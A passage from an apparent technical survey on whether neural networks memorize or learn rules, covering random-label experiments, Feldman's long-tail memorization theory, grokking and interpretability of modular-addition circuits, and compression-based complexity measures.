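*PRECOCIAL* (2026) tested epiplexity in a different setting, where a network trains on artificial data generated by short programs before training on real text. It measured each program's epiplexity with a very small network and the prequential formula. Programs with higher epiplexity tended to produce networks that later predicted Wikipedia text better, with a rank correlation of −0.64 between epiplexity and prediction error. The final loss on the artificial data, which reflects how random the data look, had almost no correlation with that error (−0.08). But epiplexity was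 much worse at ranking similar programs. In two of three automated searches for better programs, the final program led to better predictions of real text than a program from the fifth round, but had lower epiplexity.

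## Image classifiers trained on random labels and rare examples

A network that fits photographs with their real labels may have learned a rule relating the two. In *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016) trained networks on random labels, so there was no rule to learn.

### Labels with nothing to learn

The researchers used two standard collections of labeled photographs. CIFAR10 has 50,000 training images and 10,000 test images in ten classes, such as airplane, frog and truck. ImageNet has about 1.28 million training images in 1,000 classes. They trained each network twice with the same settings, once on the true labels and once on a copy of the data with every label replaced by a random one. The results below are for networks trained without regularization (techniques meant to discourage memorization).

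| Network and dataset | True labels: training / test accuracy | Random labels: training / test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Small Inception, CIFAR10 | 100% / 85.75% | 100% / 9.78% |
| Small Alexnet, CIFAR10 | 100% / 76.07% | 99.82% / 9.86% |
| Three-layer perceptron, CIFAR10 | 100% / 52.39% | 100% / 10.48% |
| Inception V3, ImageNet | 99.53% / 59.80% | 95.20% / 0.11% |

With random labels, test accuracy was at the level of guessing, one in ten for CIFAR10 and one in 1,000 for ImageNet. Training accuracy hardly changed, and training took only a small constant factor longer. The networks also fitted the CIFAR10 training set when Zhang and colleagues shuffled each image's pixels in a different order or replaced the images with random noise. The networks fitted these images faster than real photographs with random labels, perhaps because noise images differ more from one another than two photographs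 of frogs do.

As with random answers in the addition table, a perfect score on random labels proves that the network memorized them. The 50,000 CIFAR10 labels take about 166,000 bits to list, so the network must store roughly that much information about individual images. The small Inception network had 1,649,402 parameters. At 32 bits each, they take up about 53 million bits, over 300 times as many as the labels.

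Zhang and colleagues also prove that a two-layer network with 2n + d weights can store any such table for n different inputs of d numbers each. The first layer places the inputs at different points along a line. The second adds up n pieces, each of which is zero up to its own starting point and then rises or falls in a straight line. With one starting point just before each input, the slopes can be set from left to right so that every output is correct. For CIFAR10 images cropped to 28 by 28 pixels in three colors, this takes 102,352 weights.

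A network that can learn the rule can therefore also memorize the examples, so neither its size nor its training accuracy shows which it has done. It can also do both at once. When only some of the labels were random, the networks still fitted all of them, and test accuracy fell steadily as the share of random labels rose. They had learned from the true labels while memorizing the false ones.

The experiment also ruled out a popular explanation of why networks succeed on new images. Classical learning theory guarantees that training error is close to test error if the learner can choose only from a sufficiently limited class of models. Large networks can represent too many models for this guarantee to apply, but the explanation was that training might reach only a small enough part of them for it to hold. Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn (2026) explain in *Benign interpolation and Occam's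 razor* that the random labels count against this idea because the same training procedure reached models with almost no training error and chance-level test accuracy. Regularization doesn't explain the networks' success either. On ImageNet, Inception V3 reached 77.84 percent test accuracy with all the regularizers on and still reached 59.80 percent with none. With two of them on, it fitted 91 percent of the random labels.

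None of this shows that a network trained on true labels memorizes them. It also doesn't contradict the classical theory, which gives conditions that guarantee success but allows that a learner may succeed without them. According to many newer explanations, training favors the simplest of the models that fit the data. Sterkenburg and colleagues object that no theorem connects a single model's simplicity to its success on new cases, and that description length depends on the encoding. An example from Zhang and colleagues supports their caution. Preprocessing images of handwritten digits cut a simple model's test error from 1.2 to 0.6 percent, but the size of its weights, a common measure of complexity, rose from about 220 to 390.

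### Shared patterns come first

In *A Closer Look at Memorization in Deep Networks* (2017), Arpit, Jastrzębski and colleagues tested whether networks treat real data the way they treat noise. If a network stored every example separately, no example should be much easier than another. They trained 100 networks for one pass through the data, each from a different random start, and counted how often the networks misclassified each of 1,000 examples. With real data, the networks got many examples either right nearly every time or wrong nearly every time. With noise in place of the images, error rates varied between examples no more than chance would produce.

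They then randomized between 20 and 80 percent of the labels. Accuracy on held-out images with true labels peaked before the network had fitted its training set, then fell as the network fitted the random labels. Over the same period, a tiny change in the pixels could alter the predicted class of a sharply rising share of images, which suggests that the network was drawing more complicated boundaries between classes.

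The essay *Memorization vs. generalization in deep learning* gives a plausible reason why models learn shared patterns before they memorize random labels. Training adjusts the parameters to reduce the error on each example. A thousand images that share a pattern all push the parameters in the same direction, while no other images reinforce a random label on one image. Engineers use this order of learning to clean data. According to *ChronoSelect* (2025), many methods for learning from unreliable labels assume that examples with a consistently small training error are probably labeled correctly.

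*Neural Networks Learn Statistics of Increasing Complexity* (Belrose, Pope and colleagues, 2024) identified some of the patterns that networks learn first. The researchers altered images from one class so that each pixel had the same range of values as in another class. A dog altered to match the goldfish class still looks like a dog, with slightly redder fur. But between roughly 16 and 4,096 training steps, networks tended to classify such images as the class they had been altered to match. In a second test, the researchers generated images that matched a class only in the average of each pixel and in how pairs of pixels vary together. For CIFAR10, these images look nothing like airplanes or frogs to a person. Networks classified them well early in training and later lost the ability.

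Early in training, the network has learned a rule, since the few pixel statistics it uses work on thousands of images and on new ones. But this is not the intended rule, because it counts a dog with reddish fur as a goldfish. Learning simple patterns first therefore protects against memorization for a while without ensuring that the network finds the intended rule.

Belrose and colleagues later found a similar order in language models, which first match the frequencies of single tokens and pairs of tokens. *A theory of learning data statistics in diffusion models* (2026) reports it in diffusion models, which generate images by removing noise. But *Position* (2026) points out that networks may favor frequent patterns rather than simple ones, and that the frequent patterns in natural data may happen to be simple. *Sometimes less is more* (2026) describes work showing that the bias toward simplicity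 is so strong in transformers, the networks behind most language models, that researchers can construct noisy datasets that transformers fail to learn from.

Networks trained on random labels can also learn more than a lookup table of their examples. *What Do Neural Networks Learn When Trained With Random Labels?* (2020) found that such training can help a network learn real labels afterwards, though under some conditions it hurts. *An Information Budget for Label-Noise Memorization, and What Statistical Complexity Tracks* (2026) cites a result by Ketha and Ramaswamy that networks which memorize shuffled labels can keep information in their internal layers that helps predict the true labels.

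### Why rare examples are worth storing

Feldman (2019), in *Does Learning Require Memorization?*, argues that memorization is often necessary for the best possible accuracy on new cases, although so far it has looked like something that happens after the useful learning is over.

The argument starts from the fact that a class such as "bird" contains a few common subtypes and many rare ones, which differ in species, pose and viewpoint. A network may be unable to label a subtype correctly until it has seen a member, so if a subtype appears once in the training data, the network can learn it only from that example. Fitting the example is useful if the subtype makes up about one in n of all images, where n is the number of training examples, because new members will then turn up often enough to matter. If the subtype is far rarer, they will almost never turn up. Since a single appearance isn't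 enough to distinguish these cases, a network has to fit the useless examples in order to fit the useful ones.

A small example adapted from Feldman shows the size of the effect. Suppose there are 1,000 training images and two possible labels, and that knowing the label of one subtype doesn't help predict the label of another. Half of all images come from 500 uncommon subtypes, each accounting for one in 1,000 images. The other half come from 500,000 very rare subtypes, each accounting for one in a million.

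- An uncommon subtype appears exactly once in the training set with probability 1,000 × 0.001 × 0.999⁹⁹⁹ ≈ 0.368, so about 184 of them do.
- A very rare subtype appears exactly once with probability of about 0.001, so about 500 of them do.
- Of the 684 images that are the only one of their subtype, 27 percent are therefore worth fitting.

A learner that fits every training image gets new images right if their subtype appeared in training and guesses on the rest. Its error on new images is about 34.2 percent, compared with about 43.4 percent for a learner that guesses on all 684 subtypes. Almost all of the 9.2-point difference comes from the 184 uncommon subtypes. The 500 very rare subtypes together contribute only 0.025 points, but the learner can't distinguish them from the uncommon ones.

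Feldman proves a general version. Each unfitted example that is the only one of its subtype adds to the expected error an amount τ₁, the average frequency of such subtypes:

τ₁ = E[α²(1 − α)ⁿ⁻¹] / E[α(1 − α)ⁿ⁻¹]

Here α is the frequency of a subtype and E is the average over all subtypes. In the small case, τ₁ is about 0.27/n. For 50,000 examples and 50,000 subtypes whose frequencies follow Zipf's law (the second most common is half as frequent as the first, the third a third as frequent, and so on), τ₁ is about 0.47/n. In this second case, about 17 percent of the examples are the only one of their subtype, and in a ten-class problem a learner that doesn't fit them does about 7 percentage points worse than the best possible. If no subtypes have frequencies near 1/n, this gap nearly disappears.

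The same reasoning applies to some wrong labels. If an image is the only one of its subtype and its label is more likely to be right than any other, the learner does best to fit that label, even though some labels fitted this way will be wrong. When a mislabeled image has many similar, correctly labeled images in the training set, the learner can infer the right label from them, and memorizing the wrong one may do harm. The 2025 survey *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* accepts the theory but warns that memorization may hurt when many labels are wrong, and that it is unclear how far the formal results apply to typical datasets.

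### A score for each example

To say when a learner has memorized a label, Feldman compares training with and without the example. Let A be the training procedure, S the training set, and (xᵢ, yᵢ) the i-th example with its label. Then

mem(A, S, i) = Pr[h(xᵢ) = yᵢ when A trains h on S] − Pr[h(xᵢ) = yᵢ when A trains h on S without example i]

The probabilities are over the randomness of training, such as the starting parameters. *We Should Distinguish Unlearning From Untraining* (2026) still uses this score, under the name counterfactual memorization. Several measures for language models build on the same idea.

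In the small case above, the learner that fits everything gives an image that is the only one of its subtype the right label with probability 1 if the image is in the training set and 1/2 if it is not. The image's score is therefore 0.5, whether it is useful or useless. An image scores 0 if the training set contains another image of its subtype, because the learner can get the label from that one. In the corrupted addition table, a system with the rule and a list of exceptions would score 0 on the correct entries and 1 on the errors.

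A score of 0 means that the network can learn the answer from the rest of the data, but it doesn't show that the network uses the intended rule. If a network recognizes trucks by the road beneath them, removing one truck from the training data changes nothing, because the network can learn the same shortcut from the other trucks.

Feldman also shows that the average score equals the expected gap between training and test accuracy. In the small case, 684 images at 0.5 and 316 at 0 average 0.342, matching the 34.2 percent error on new images. By the same relation, the small Inception network had an average score of about 0.14 on the true CIFAR10 labels and 0.90 on the random ones, though its training accuracy was 100 percent in both cases.

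This helps settle a disagreement with Arpit and colleagues. They found that some regularizers, especially dropout, which switches off random parts of the network during training, made random labels much harder to fit but didn't lower accuracy on real images. This seemed to show that learning doesn't need memorization, but Feldman points out that nearly all of those networks still fitted the real training images almost perfectly, while their test accuracy was at most 78 percent. The gap of over 20 points between training and test accuracy means they had memorized many of the real labels.

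### Measuring which images networks memorize

Computing the score directly would take millions of training runs for a dataset of 50,000 images. In *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why*, Feldman and Zhang (2020) estimated it with far fewer runs by training each network on a random 70 percent of the data. For any image, about 30 percent of the networks were trained without it, so they could use the same networks to score every image. They trained 2,000 networks for ImageNet and 4,000 for CIFAR-100, which has 50,000 training images in 100 classes.

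About 32 percent of ImageNet's training images scored 0.3 or more. The highest-scoring images were a mix of atypical, ambiguous and mislabeled pictures. Removing that 32 percent lowered test accuracy by about 3.4 points, compared with 2.6 points for removing the same number of images at random. The memorized images were therefore slightly more useful than average.

The theory also predicts that a memorized image helps with particular test images. Feldman and Zhang looked for pairs from the same class in which the training image had a score of at least 0.25 and including it in training raised accuracy on the test image by at least 15 points. They found 1,641 pairs in ImageNet and 1,015 in CIFAR-100. The ImageNet pairs involved 1,462 test images, and 1,298 of these depended this strongly on only one training image.

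In CIFAR-100 they removed every training image that belonged to such a pair and trained again. Test accuracy fell from 76.06 to 73.52 percent. Nearly all of the loss came from the 888 test images in the pairs, where accuracy fell from 72.14 to 45.38 percent. This is direct evidence that fitting single examples helps with similar new ones. Some of the benefit is an artifact, however, because pairs with an influence above 40 points were almost always near-duplicates or photographs from the same series. More than 80 percent of the pairs had a weaker influence, and most of these looked alike without coming from the same series.

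In *Random Label Prediction Heads for Studying Memorization in Deep Neural Networks*, Becker, Konrad and colleagues (2026) trained a network on ImageNet's true labels and also assigned each image a random label. They trained an extra output layer to predict the random labels from the network's internal features, without letting it influence those features. By the end of training, the layer predicted about 70 percent of the random labels correctly, with 100,000 possible labels for each image. The same layer failed on an untrained network, so training on true labels had made the features specific enough to identify individual images. Feldman's score measures a different kind of memorization, since a network may recognize an image without needing to train on it to predict its true label.

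Becker and colleagues then penalized the network whenever the extra layer succeeded. Test accuracy on the full ImageNet rose by 1.5 points to 68.5 percent. It also rose when they had added wrong labels. Accuracy fell on CIFAR-100, and the penalty didn't help on smaller portions of ImageNet. The network could no longer predict rare classes correctly on a version of ImageNet that had many of them. These results fit the long-tail argument, because memorization helped where examples were scarce and hurt where the network had enough data to learn from shared features. *Memorizing Long-tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition* (2025) argues that memorized rare examples can also help a model handle new combinations of rare features.

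Whether a classifier learned a rule or memorized often depends on the example, and one network can do both within a single class. Feldman and Zhang show ImageNet pictures labeled "bobsled" with memorization scores near 0, which the network would have labeled correctly without training on them, and others with scores near 1, which it labeled correctly only because they were in its training set.

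## Modular addition, where the learned rule can be read from the weights

Modular addition is easier to study than image classification. The rule fits on one line, there are few enough input pairs to test them all, and researchers have worked out from the parameters of trained networks how those networks compute the answers. Nobody can write down the rule that separates photographs of dogs from photographs of frogs, so studies of image classifiers have to infer from a network's behavior what it learned.

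### Success long after memorization

Power, Burda and colleagues (2022), in *Grokking*, trained small transformers to fill in the missing entries of tables for operations such as addition and division modulo 97. Each number appeared as an arbitrary symbol, so nothing in the symbols themselves indicated that 12 comes after 11. The network had to learn how the numbers relate from the table entries alone.

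In one run, the network trained on half of the table for division modulo 97, where x divided by y is the number that gives x when multiplied by y. It got nearly all the training questions right within 1,000 steps. Its accuracy on the other half stayed close to chance until about 100,000 steps and became nearly perfect only after close to a million. Power and colleagues named this delayed success grokking. Anyone who stopped the run at 50,000 steps would have concluded that the network had only memorized its half of the table.

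The final score rules out a pure lookup table, because the network never saw the held-out answers and so couldn't have stored them. A lookup table for addition could use one shortcut. Because the order of the numbers doesn't matter, a table that holds 60 + 70 can also answer 70 + 60. But if it stores 30 percent of the sums modulo 113, the shortcut gets only about 30 percent of the held-out questions right, which is far from a perfect score.

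Some networks did not get past memorization. Power and colleagues trained networks on x³ + xy² + y modulo 97, and even with 95 percent of the table to learn from, the networks failed on held-out entries within the training limit. This short formula describes the whole table, so the data contained a rule that the networks did not find.

Networks took longer to grok when they had less training data. In a table of the results of combining rearrangements of five objects, when the training set held 25 to 30 percent of the table, removing 1 percent of the data raised the median time by 40 to 50 percent. The most helpful change to the training procedure was weight decay, which shrinks every parameter slightly at each step. With it, networks needed less than half as much data as they did with most of the alternatives.

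### Addition as rotation

*Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (Nanda, Chan and colleagues, 2023) explains how one such network adds. Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to translate a network's parameters into a procedure that people can follow. The network is a one-layer transformer trained on 30 percent of the addition table modulo 113. It represents each number by a list of 128 values, called an embedding. An attention layer combines the embeddings of the two numbers, and a layer of 512 neurons processes the result. An output layer then gives each of the 113 possible answers a score, called a logit, and the network outputs the answer with the highest logit.

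The network adds by rotation. Picture the numbers from 0 to 112 spaced evenly around a circle, like the hours on a clock. Turning by a steps and then by b steps ends at a + b, and passing the top of the circle takes care of the remainder. The network uses several circles at once, each with its own frequency k, which means that one step covers k/113 of a full turn. The number a then lies at the angle wa, where w = 2πk/113, and the embedding holds the cosine and sine of that angle. The middle layers combine the two numbers according to the standard identities

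cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa) cos(wb) − sin(wa) sin(wb)

sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa) cos(wb) + cos(wa) sin(wb)

For each candidate answer c, the output layer then computes

cos(w(a + b − c)) = cos(w(a + b)) cos(wc) + sin(w(a + b)) sin(wc)

This equals 1 when c is the right answer, because a + b − c is then 0 or 113, which is a whole number of turns. For every other c it is below 1.

With a single frequency, some wrong answers score very close to 1, so the network adds up the scores from five frequencies (k = 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52). The table shows the totals for 60 + 70, which is 17 modulo 113, with each frequency weighted equally.

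| Candidate | k = 14 | k = 35 | k = 41 | k = 42 | k = 52 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 17 (correct) | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 5.00 |
| 18 | 0.71 | −0.37 | −0.65 | −0.69 | −0.97 | −1.97 |
| 25 | 1.00 | −0.99 | 0.82 | 0.99 | −0.42 | 1.40 |
| 33 | 0.99 | 0.96 | 0.34 | 0.94 | −0.65 | 2.59 |

At frequency 14, the eight steps from 17 to 25 cover 112/113 of a turn, so 25 is almost at the same position as 17 and scores 0.998. At frequency 35, the two are nearly opposite. No wrong answer has a sum above 2.59, a little over half the sum for the correct one.

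### Removing parts of the network

The evidence for this reading starts with patterns in the parameters. Any function of the 113 numbers can be written as a sum of waves with up to 56 distinct frequencies. Only six of these frequencies were noticeable in the embeddings, and later layers used only five of those. For 433 of the 512 neurons, a single frequency explained more than 85 percent of the variation in activity. A weighted sum of the five cosines explained 95 percent of the variation in the logits.

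A formula can match a network's outputs without describing how the network computes them, so Nanda and colleagues also removed parts of the computation, which is called ablation. Removing any one of the five frequencies from the logits raised the loss significantly. Removing everything except the five lowered it by 70 percent, so the rest was noise that slightly hurt performance. They also blocked the ten signals the output layer uses, a cosine and a sine for each frequency. The loss rose to 5.27, worse than the 4.73 a network would get by giving all 113 answers the same probability.

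Four more networks with different random starting parameters also added by rotation, using three or four frequencies each. The frequencies differed between networks.

### The rule forms before test accuracy shows it

Once they knew the five frequencies, Nanda and colleagues could look for the rule in copies of the network saved earlier in training. They used two progress measures, quantities that change gradually while the network's visible performance jumps. Restricted loss is the loss when only the five frequencies remain in the logits, so it falls as the rotation method improves. Excluded loss is the loss on the training examples when those frequencies are removed. It stays low while the network relies on stored answers, which hardly use those frequencies, and rises as the network comes to depend on rotation.

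The two measures divide training into three phases. An epoch is one pass through the training examples.

| Phase | Epochs | Restricted loss | Excluded loss | Held-out loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memorization | 0–1,400 | high | falls | high |
| Circuit formation | 1,400–9,400 | begins to fall | rises | high |
| Cleanup | 9,400–14,000 | keeps falling | levels off | drops suddenly |

During the second phase, training and held-out loss barely changed for 8,000 epochs. Meanwhile, the network built the rotation circuit (a circuit is a part of a network that does a particular computation) and gradually came to rely on it for the training questions. But the stored answers still affected the logits and interfered with the rule on held-out questions. Held-out accuracy jumped only when weight decay removed the stored answers. A network can therefore fail on held-out data even after it has learned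 a rule, though success is still good evidence that it learned one.

A practical weakness of the measures is that Nanda and colleagues had to understand the finished network before they could define them. According to the review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), this is typical of progress measures. One variant avoids using the final frequencies by calculating the excluded loss for each of the 56 frequencies and taking the largest, but it still assumes that the network will learn to add by rotation. Neither version predicts when the jump will come.

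### Why the rule replaces the stored answers

Nanda and colleagues' networks did not grok without weight decay or some other form of regularization. Varma, Shah and colleagues (2023) offer a reason in *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency*. A network that already answers every training question correctly can still lower its loss by raising the correct logits, which makes it more confident. This usually takes larger parameters, but weight decay shrinks them. Training therefore favors whichever circuit produces large logits with small parameters, a property Varma and colleagues call efficiency.

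On this account, grokking happens when a network can fit its training data with either a memorizing circuit or a generalizing one, and the generalizing circuit is more efficient but slower to develop. The network memorizes first, then shifts from the memorizing circuit to the generalizing one. Varma and colleagues checked this in a small simulation with two fixed lookup tables, one correct on the test questions and one wrong. Training could adjust the strength of each table. The simulation reproduced the delay in generalization. When they made the correct table less efficient, test loss never fell, and when they let both tables gain strength at the same speed, there was no delay.

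The amount of training data affects which circuit is more efficient. Only the memorizing circuit needs larger parameters with each new example, just as the list of answers grows with each new entry while the program for addition stays the same length. Below some critical number of examples, memorization should require smaller parameters than the rule.

To test this, Varma and colleagues trained networks on random answers, which could only be memorized. As the training set grew, these networks needed larger parameters to reach the same logits, while networks that used only the rotation method did not.

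They also predicted from this account that a network could lose a rule it had already learned, which they call ungrokking. They trained networks on the full addition table until every answer was right, then continued training on only a small part of it. When that part was small enough, accuracy on the other entries fell to nearly zero, although the rule still fitted every example left in the training set. As they had predicted, this happened at about the same dataset size regardless of the strength of the weight decay. They also found ungrokking on many other tables.

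Near the critical size, a network might end up with a mixture of the two circuits. To look for this, Varma and colleagues trained 200 networks on between 1,500 and 2,050 entries. At least six showed clear semi-grokking, a late rise to middling accuracy, with one reaching 83 percent. Many others stayed at middling accuracy for millions of epochs before reaching 100 percent.

The critical size depends on the network's starting parameters. Networks that started with the rule kept about 70 percent accuracy with 800 to 1,000 entries, but one that started from random parameters reached that level with about 2,000. Varma and colleagues therefore call the critical size "an oversimplified concept". These sizes are all far above the 68 entries at which a list becomes longer than the Python program for addition, so program length is a poor guide to which solution is more efficient for a network.

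Another difficulty is that Power and colleagues used no weight decay in the run that took nearly a million steps. Varma and colleagues suspect that training without weight decay also favors efficient circuits, but less strongly. They also could not directly measure the memorizing circuit, because they did not know how it works. Instead, they subtracted the rotation part from the logits and treated the remainder as the memorizing circuit's output, and warn that this underestimates it.

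Liu, Michaud and Tegmark (2022), in *Omnigrok*, attribute grokking to a mismatch between how training loss and test loss depend on the overall size of the parameters. They used this idea to produce grokking on images, language and molecules, and to eliminate it on tables like these. Miller, O'Neill and Bui (2023), in *Grokking Beyond Neural Networks*, found grokking even in linear regression, which has no layers of neurons where circuits could compete. A late jump in held-out accuracy is therefore not enough to show that a network contains a circuit like the one for addition, and researchers still have to examine the network's internals to find out.

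### How long grokking takes

Kataria (2026), in *Quantifying the Memorization-to-Generalization Transition*, measured how the wait depends on the training setup. The experiments covered 384 combinations of settings for networks with two hidden layers and no attention, on addition modulo 113 and division modulo 97. Of the 356 runs that finished, 297 reached 95 percent held-out accuracy within 150,000 steps. The number of steps T that they took roughly followed

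T ∝ D^(−2.04) × H^(−0.27) × η^(−0.50) × λ^(−0.64)

where D is the fraction of the table in the training set, H the width of the network, η the learning rate (the size of each adjustment) and λ the strength of the weight decay. Doubling the data cuts the time to about a quarter, while doubling the width cuts it by only about a sixth. Weight decay also affected whether networks succeeded at all. Nearly every run did when λ was 1 or more, but fewer than 60 percent did when it was 0.1.

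The data exponent is better supported than the width exponent. It was close to −2 for both tasks, with a standard error of 0.12. The width exponent comes from only three widths (128, 256 and 512) and has a standard error of 0.10. The formula explains 73 percent of the variation in the logarithm of T. Kataria did not test it on transformers.

The formula probably fails for small training sets too, since the smallest in the study held 30 percent of the table. In the range where Power and colleagues found waits growing by 40 to 50 percent, it would predict an increase of less than 10 percent. Their networks and task were different, but the circuit-efficiency account would suggest a steeper rise near the critical size, where the rule has little advantage over memorization.

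### Different methods behind the same answers

Two networks can both score perfectly on modular addition and use different methods. *The Clock and the Pizza* (Zhong, Liu and colleagues, 2023) compared two one-layer transformers trained on addition modulo 59, a standard one and one whose attention layer was fixed to give equal weight to both numbers. The second network therefore couldn't use attention to multiply values together, which the rotation identities require. Both networks placed the numbers on circles and learned the whole table. The standard one used rotation, which Zhong and colleagues call Clock, and the second used a different method, which they call Pizza.

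The Pizza method takes the point halfway between the two numbers. On a clock face, the midpoint of 2 and 4 lies in the direction of 3. So does the midpoint of 1 and 5, though it is closer to the center. The midpoint of 7 and 11 lies in the direction of 9, on the same line through the center. All three pairs add up to 6 modulo 12, and every other sum has its own line. The network gets the answer from the line the midpoint is on.

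The method fails for numbers on opposite sides of the circle. The midpoint of 12 and 6 is the center itself, and so is the midpoint of 1 and 7, although the sums differ. The formula for the logits contains the same weakness:

Pizza: |cos(w(a − b)/2)| × cos(w(a + b − c))

Clock: cos(w(a + b − c))

The extra factor is close to zero when a and b are nearly opposite on a circle. Several circles with different frequencies make up for this, because two numbers that are opposite on one circle are usually not opposite on another. The Pizza network got 32.8 percent of the table right with only one circle left in its embeddings, and 91.4 percent with three.

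Zhong and colleagues told the two methods apart by checking whether the correct logit depended on the distance between a and b. The Pizza formula explained about 99 percent of the variation in the second network's logits on each circle. The Clock formula explained about 75 percent, which might have looked like a reasonable fit without the Pizza formula for comparison.

Many networks did not clearly use either method. Among the one-layer transformers that reached 100 percent accuracy on held-out entries, about 34 percent had embeddings that formed clean circles. In others, the embeddings formed lines or more complicated curves, which Zhong and colleagues mostly left for later research to explain.

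McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, argue that Clock and Pizza are versions of a single, more abstract method. It resembles the Chinese remainder theorem, which identifies a number from its remainders. For example, 10 is the only number from 0 to 90 that leaves remainder 3 when divided by 7 and remainder 10 when divided by 13. A network's frequencies need not divide the modulus evenly, but each one still narrows the choice to a group of candidates. In the table for 60 + 70, frequency 14 favors 17, 25 and 33, which are eight apart. Other frequencies favor different groups, and only the correct answer belongs to all of them. McCracken and colleagues prove that the number of frequencies needed to separate the correct answer clearly from the rest grows only with the logarithm of the modulus,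 and found this pattern in networks with one to four layers.

Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the geometry and topology of representations*, go further and argue that the two types of network use the same algorithm. They studied all the neurons for a given frequency as a group instead of one by one. Across hundreds of circuits, they found that networks with fixed attention and networks with trainable attention represent the numbers in equivalent ways. *Beyond Neural Collapse* (2026) also reports that studies of modular addition regularly find the circular arrangement.

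The disagreement is partly about how much detail a description of an algorithm should include. The networks learned a rule either way, since Clock and Pizza are both much shorter than the addition table and determine every answer. The details help predict where a damaged or undertrained network will make mistakes, which for Pizza is on pairs of numbers nearly opposite each other on the circle.

Even a careful reading of the weights can miss something. McCracken and colleagues recall that one team explained how networks combine rearrangements of objects, and another team then found a different mechanism in networks trained under identical conditions. In their own work, networks with one hidden layer and no trainable embeddings use a number of frequencies equal to about half the modulus, but adding a layer or trainable embeddings reduces this to a handful. They leave this result unexplained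 and ask whether the network learns something "that both we, and prior work, fail to see".

### Proofs as a test of understanding

One way to check an interpretation of a network's weights is to see whether it makes the network's accuracy easier to prove. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, tried this on another simple task, finding the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. They trained 151 small transformers, which averaged 99.92 percent accuracy. The networks attend much more to larger numbers and copy the number they attend to most.

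The most direct way to prove a network's accuracy is to run it on all 64⁴ inputs, almost 17 million, and count the correct answers. This gives the exact figure without requiring any understanding of the network. A shorter proof uses a claim about the mechanism, such as that the order of the numbers hardly matters, to cover many inputs at once. It assumes that every part of the network the claim doesn't explain behaves as badly as possible, which gives a guaranteed minimum accuracy. If the claim is wrong or leaves out something important, the minimum is low.

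| Proof | Approximate number of arithmetic operations | Guaranteed accuracy (average) |
|---|---|---|
| Try every input | 2⁴⁷ | 99.92% |
| Treat the network's main parts separately | 2²⁵ | 95.3% |
| Also use how attention and copying work | 2²¹ | 70.2% |

The middle proof takes about four million times less computation than trying every input and loses less than five percentage points. A guess about the mechanism could achieve that only if it were largely right. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) describes the method as a way to grade an explanation's accuracy and simplicity. The method resembles a two-part code, where the explanation is the model and the cases that someone must still check by computation are the noise.

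A short proof with a high guarantee is strong evidence that researchers have understood a mechanism, but a low guarantee is harder to interpret because it may only reflect small irregularities in the network. Gross and colleagues found that networks contain many of these irregularities, with no apparent structure. They do little harm in practice, but a proof has to allow for the worst way they could combine, and that allowance grows with each step of the computation. The 70 percent guarantee is for networks that are almost always right, and some equally short proofs guaranteed almost nothing.

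### What carries over to large models

Nanda and colleagues needed a lot of manual work to explain one circuit in a network that does one task. They point out that large models use many circuits for much harder tasks, and that their progress measures apply only to small networks doing modular addition. They expect partial results at most in the near term. Researchers have already recognized parts of larger language models by analogy with small ones, including circuits that continue a passage of text when it repeats. *Understanding AI from the Inside* still describes grokking as the setting where progress measures have worked most completely.

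The sudden jump may also be rare in large models. Varma and colleagues explain that it depends on a clear gap between an inefficient way of memorizing that is learned quickly and an efficient rule that is learned slowly. Language modeling draws on many skills, including spelling, grammar and arithmetic, and they expect the circuits for these skills to develop at many different speeds.

Grokking also depends on seeing the same examples repeatedly. When Nanda and colleagues trained a network on new five-digit addition problems at every step, training and test loss fell together, although the network still learned individual digits of the answer in sudden jumps. When they limited the training set to 700 problems, the network memorized them first and grokked later. A large model that rarely sees an example twice could therefore learn a rule without a visible period of memorization.

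Some of the findings don't depend on the size of the network. A model can contain a rule before it shows in the test scores, it can lose a rule when further training favors memorization, and two models with the same scores can work differently inside. But researchers could settle whether this network had learned the intended rule by testing every possible addition question, and no one can test every input to a model that accepts any text. The effect of weight decay suggests a test that requires no knowledge of the circuits. If a network replaces thousands of stored answers with a rule, a good measure of its complexity should fall.

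## Compressed network size as a sign of rule learning

If a network can be compressed to fewer bits than a list of the answers takes, and still gives every answer correctly, it can't be a lookup table. For example, listing the answers to 2,554 questions about addition modulo 113, a fifth of the table, takes about 17,400 bits. If a trained network still answers all 2,554 questions correctly after being compressed to 10,000 bits, it can't have stored every answer separately, so it must be using some regularity. The comparison is fair only if researchers fix the network's design and the decompression program before anyone sees the answers, because otherwise information about the answers could be built into them.

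Like any test based on compression, this one can give evidence that a network learned a rule, but not that it memorized its examples. A network that stays large after compression may have stored its answers, or it may contain a short rule that the compressor did not exploit.

### Removing the noise from the weights

An ordinary compression program such as bzip2 hardly shrinks a file of a network's weights (its parameters), so this obvious way to measure the network's complexity works poorly. As DeMoss, Sapora and colleagues (2024) explain in *The Complexity Dynamics of Grokking*, training starts from random weights and adds more randomness, much of which stays in the finished network. This randomness doesn't compress, so it accounts for most of the compressed file's size.

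Their solution is to let the loss determine what to throw away. JPEG compression discards details of a photograph that people don't notice, and in the same way one can discard any detail of the weights that hardly affects the network's performance. Let θ be the weights, θ′ a simplified version of them, D the training data and L the loss. For a tolerance ε, the complexity of the network is

r(ε) = min { K(θ′) : |L(θ, D) − L(θ′, D)| < ε }

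This is an algorithmic rate-distortion function, the smallest number of bits that describes an object to within a given error. It resembles the structure function with the axes exchanged. MDL also suggests choosing the ε that minimizes r(ε) plus the bits needed to correct the simplified network's answers, and a network that performs slightly worse can give a shorter total.

K can't be computed, so DeMoss and colleagues search for a short description in three steps:

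1. Simplify each weight matrix. Any matrix is a sum of simple patterns, each the product of one column and one row of numbers. The procedure keeps the strongest patterns and drops the rest, which is called low-rank approximation. A matrix of 128 by 512 has 65,536 entries, but ten patterns take only about 6,400 numbers. With more than 102 patterns there is no saving, and the procedure keeps the original matrix.
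2. Round every remaining number to a multiple of some step size.
3. Check the loss. If it has changed by less than ε, compress the result with bzip2 and record its size.

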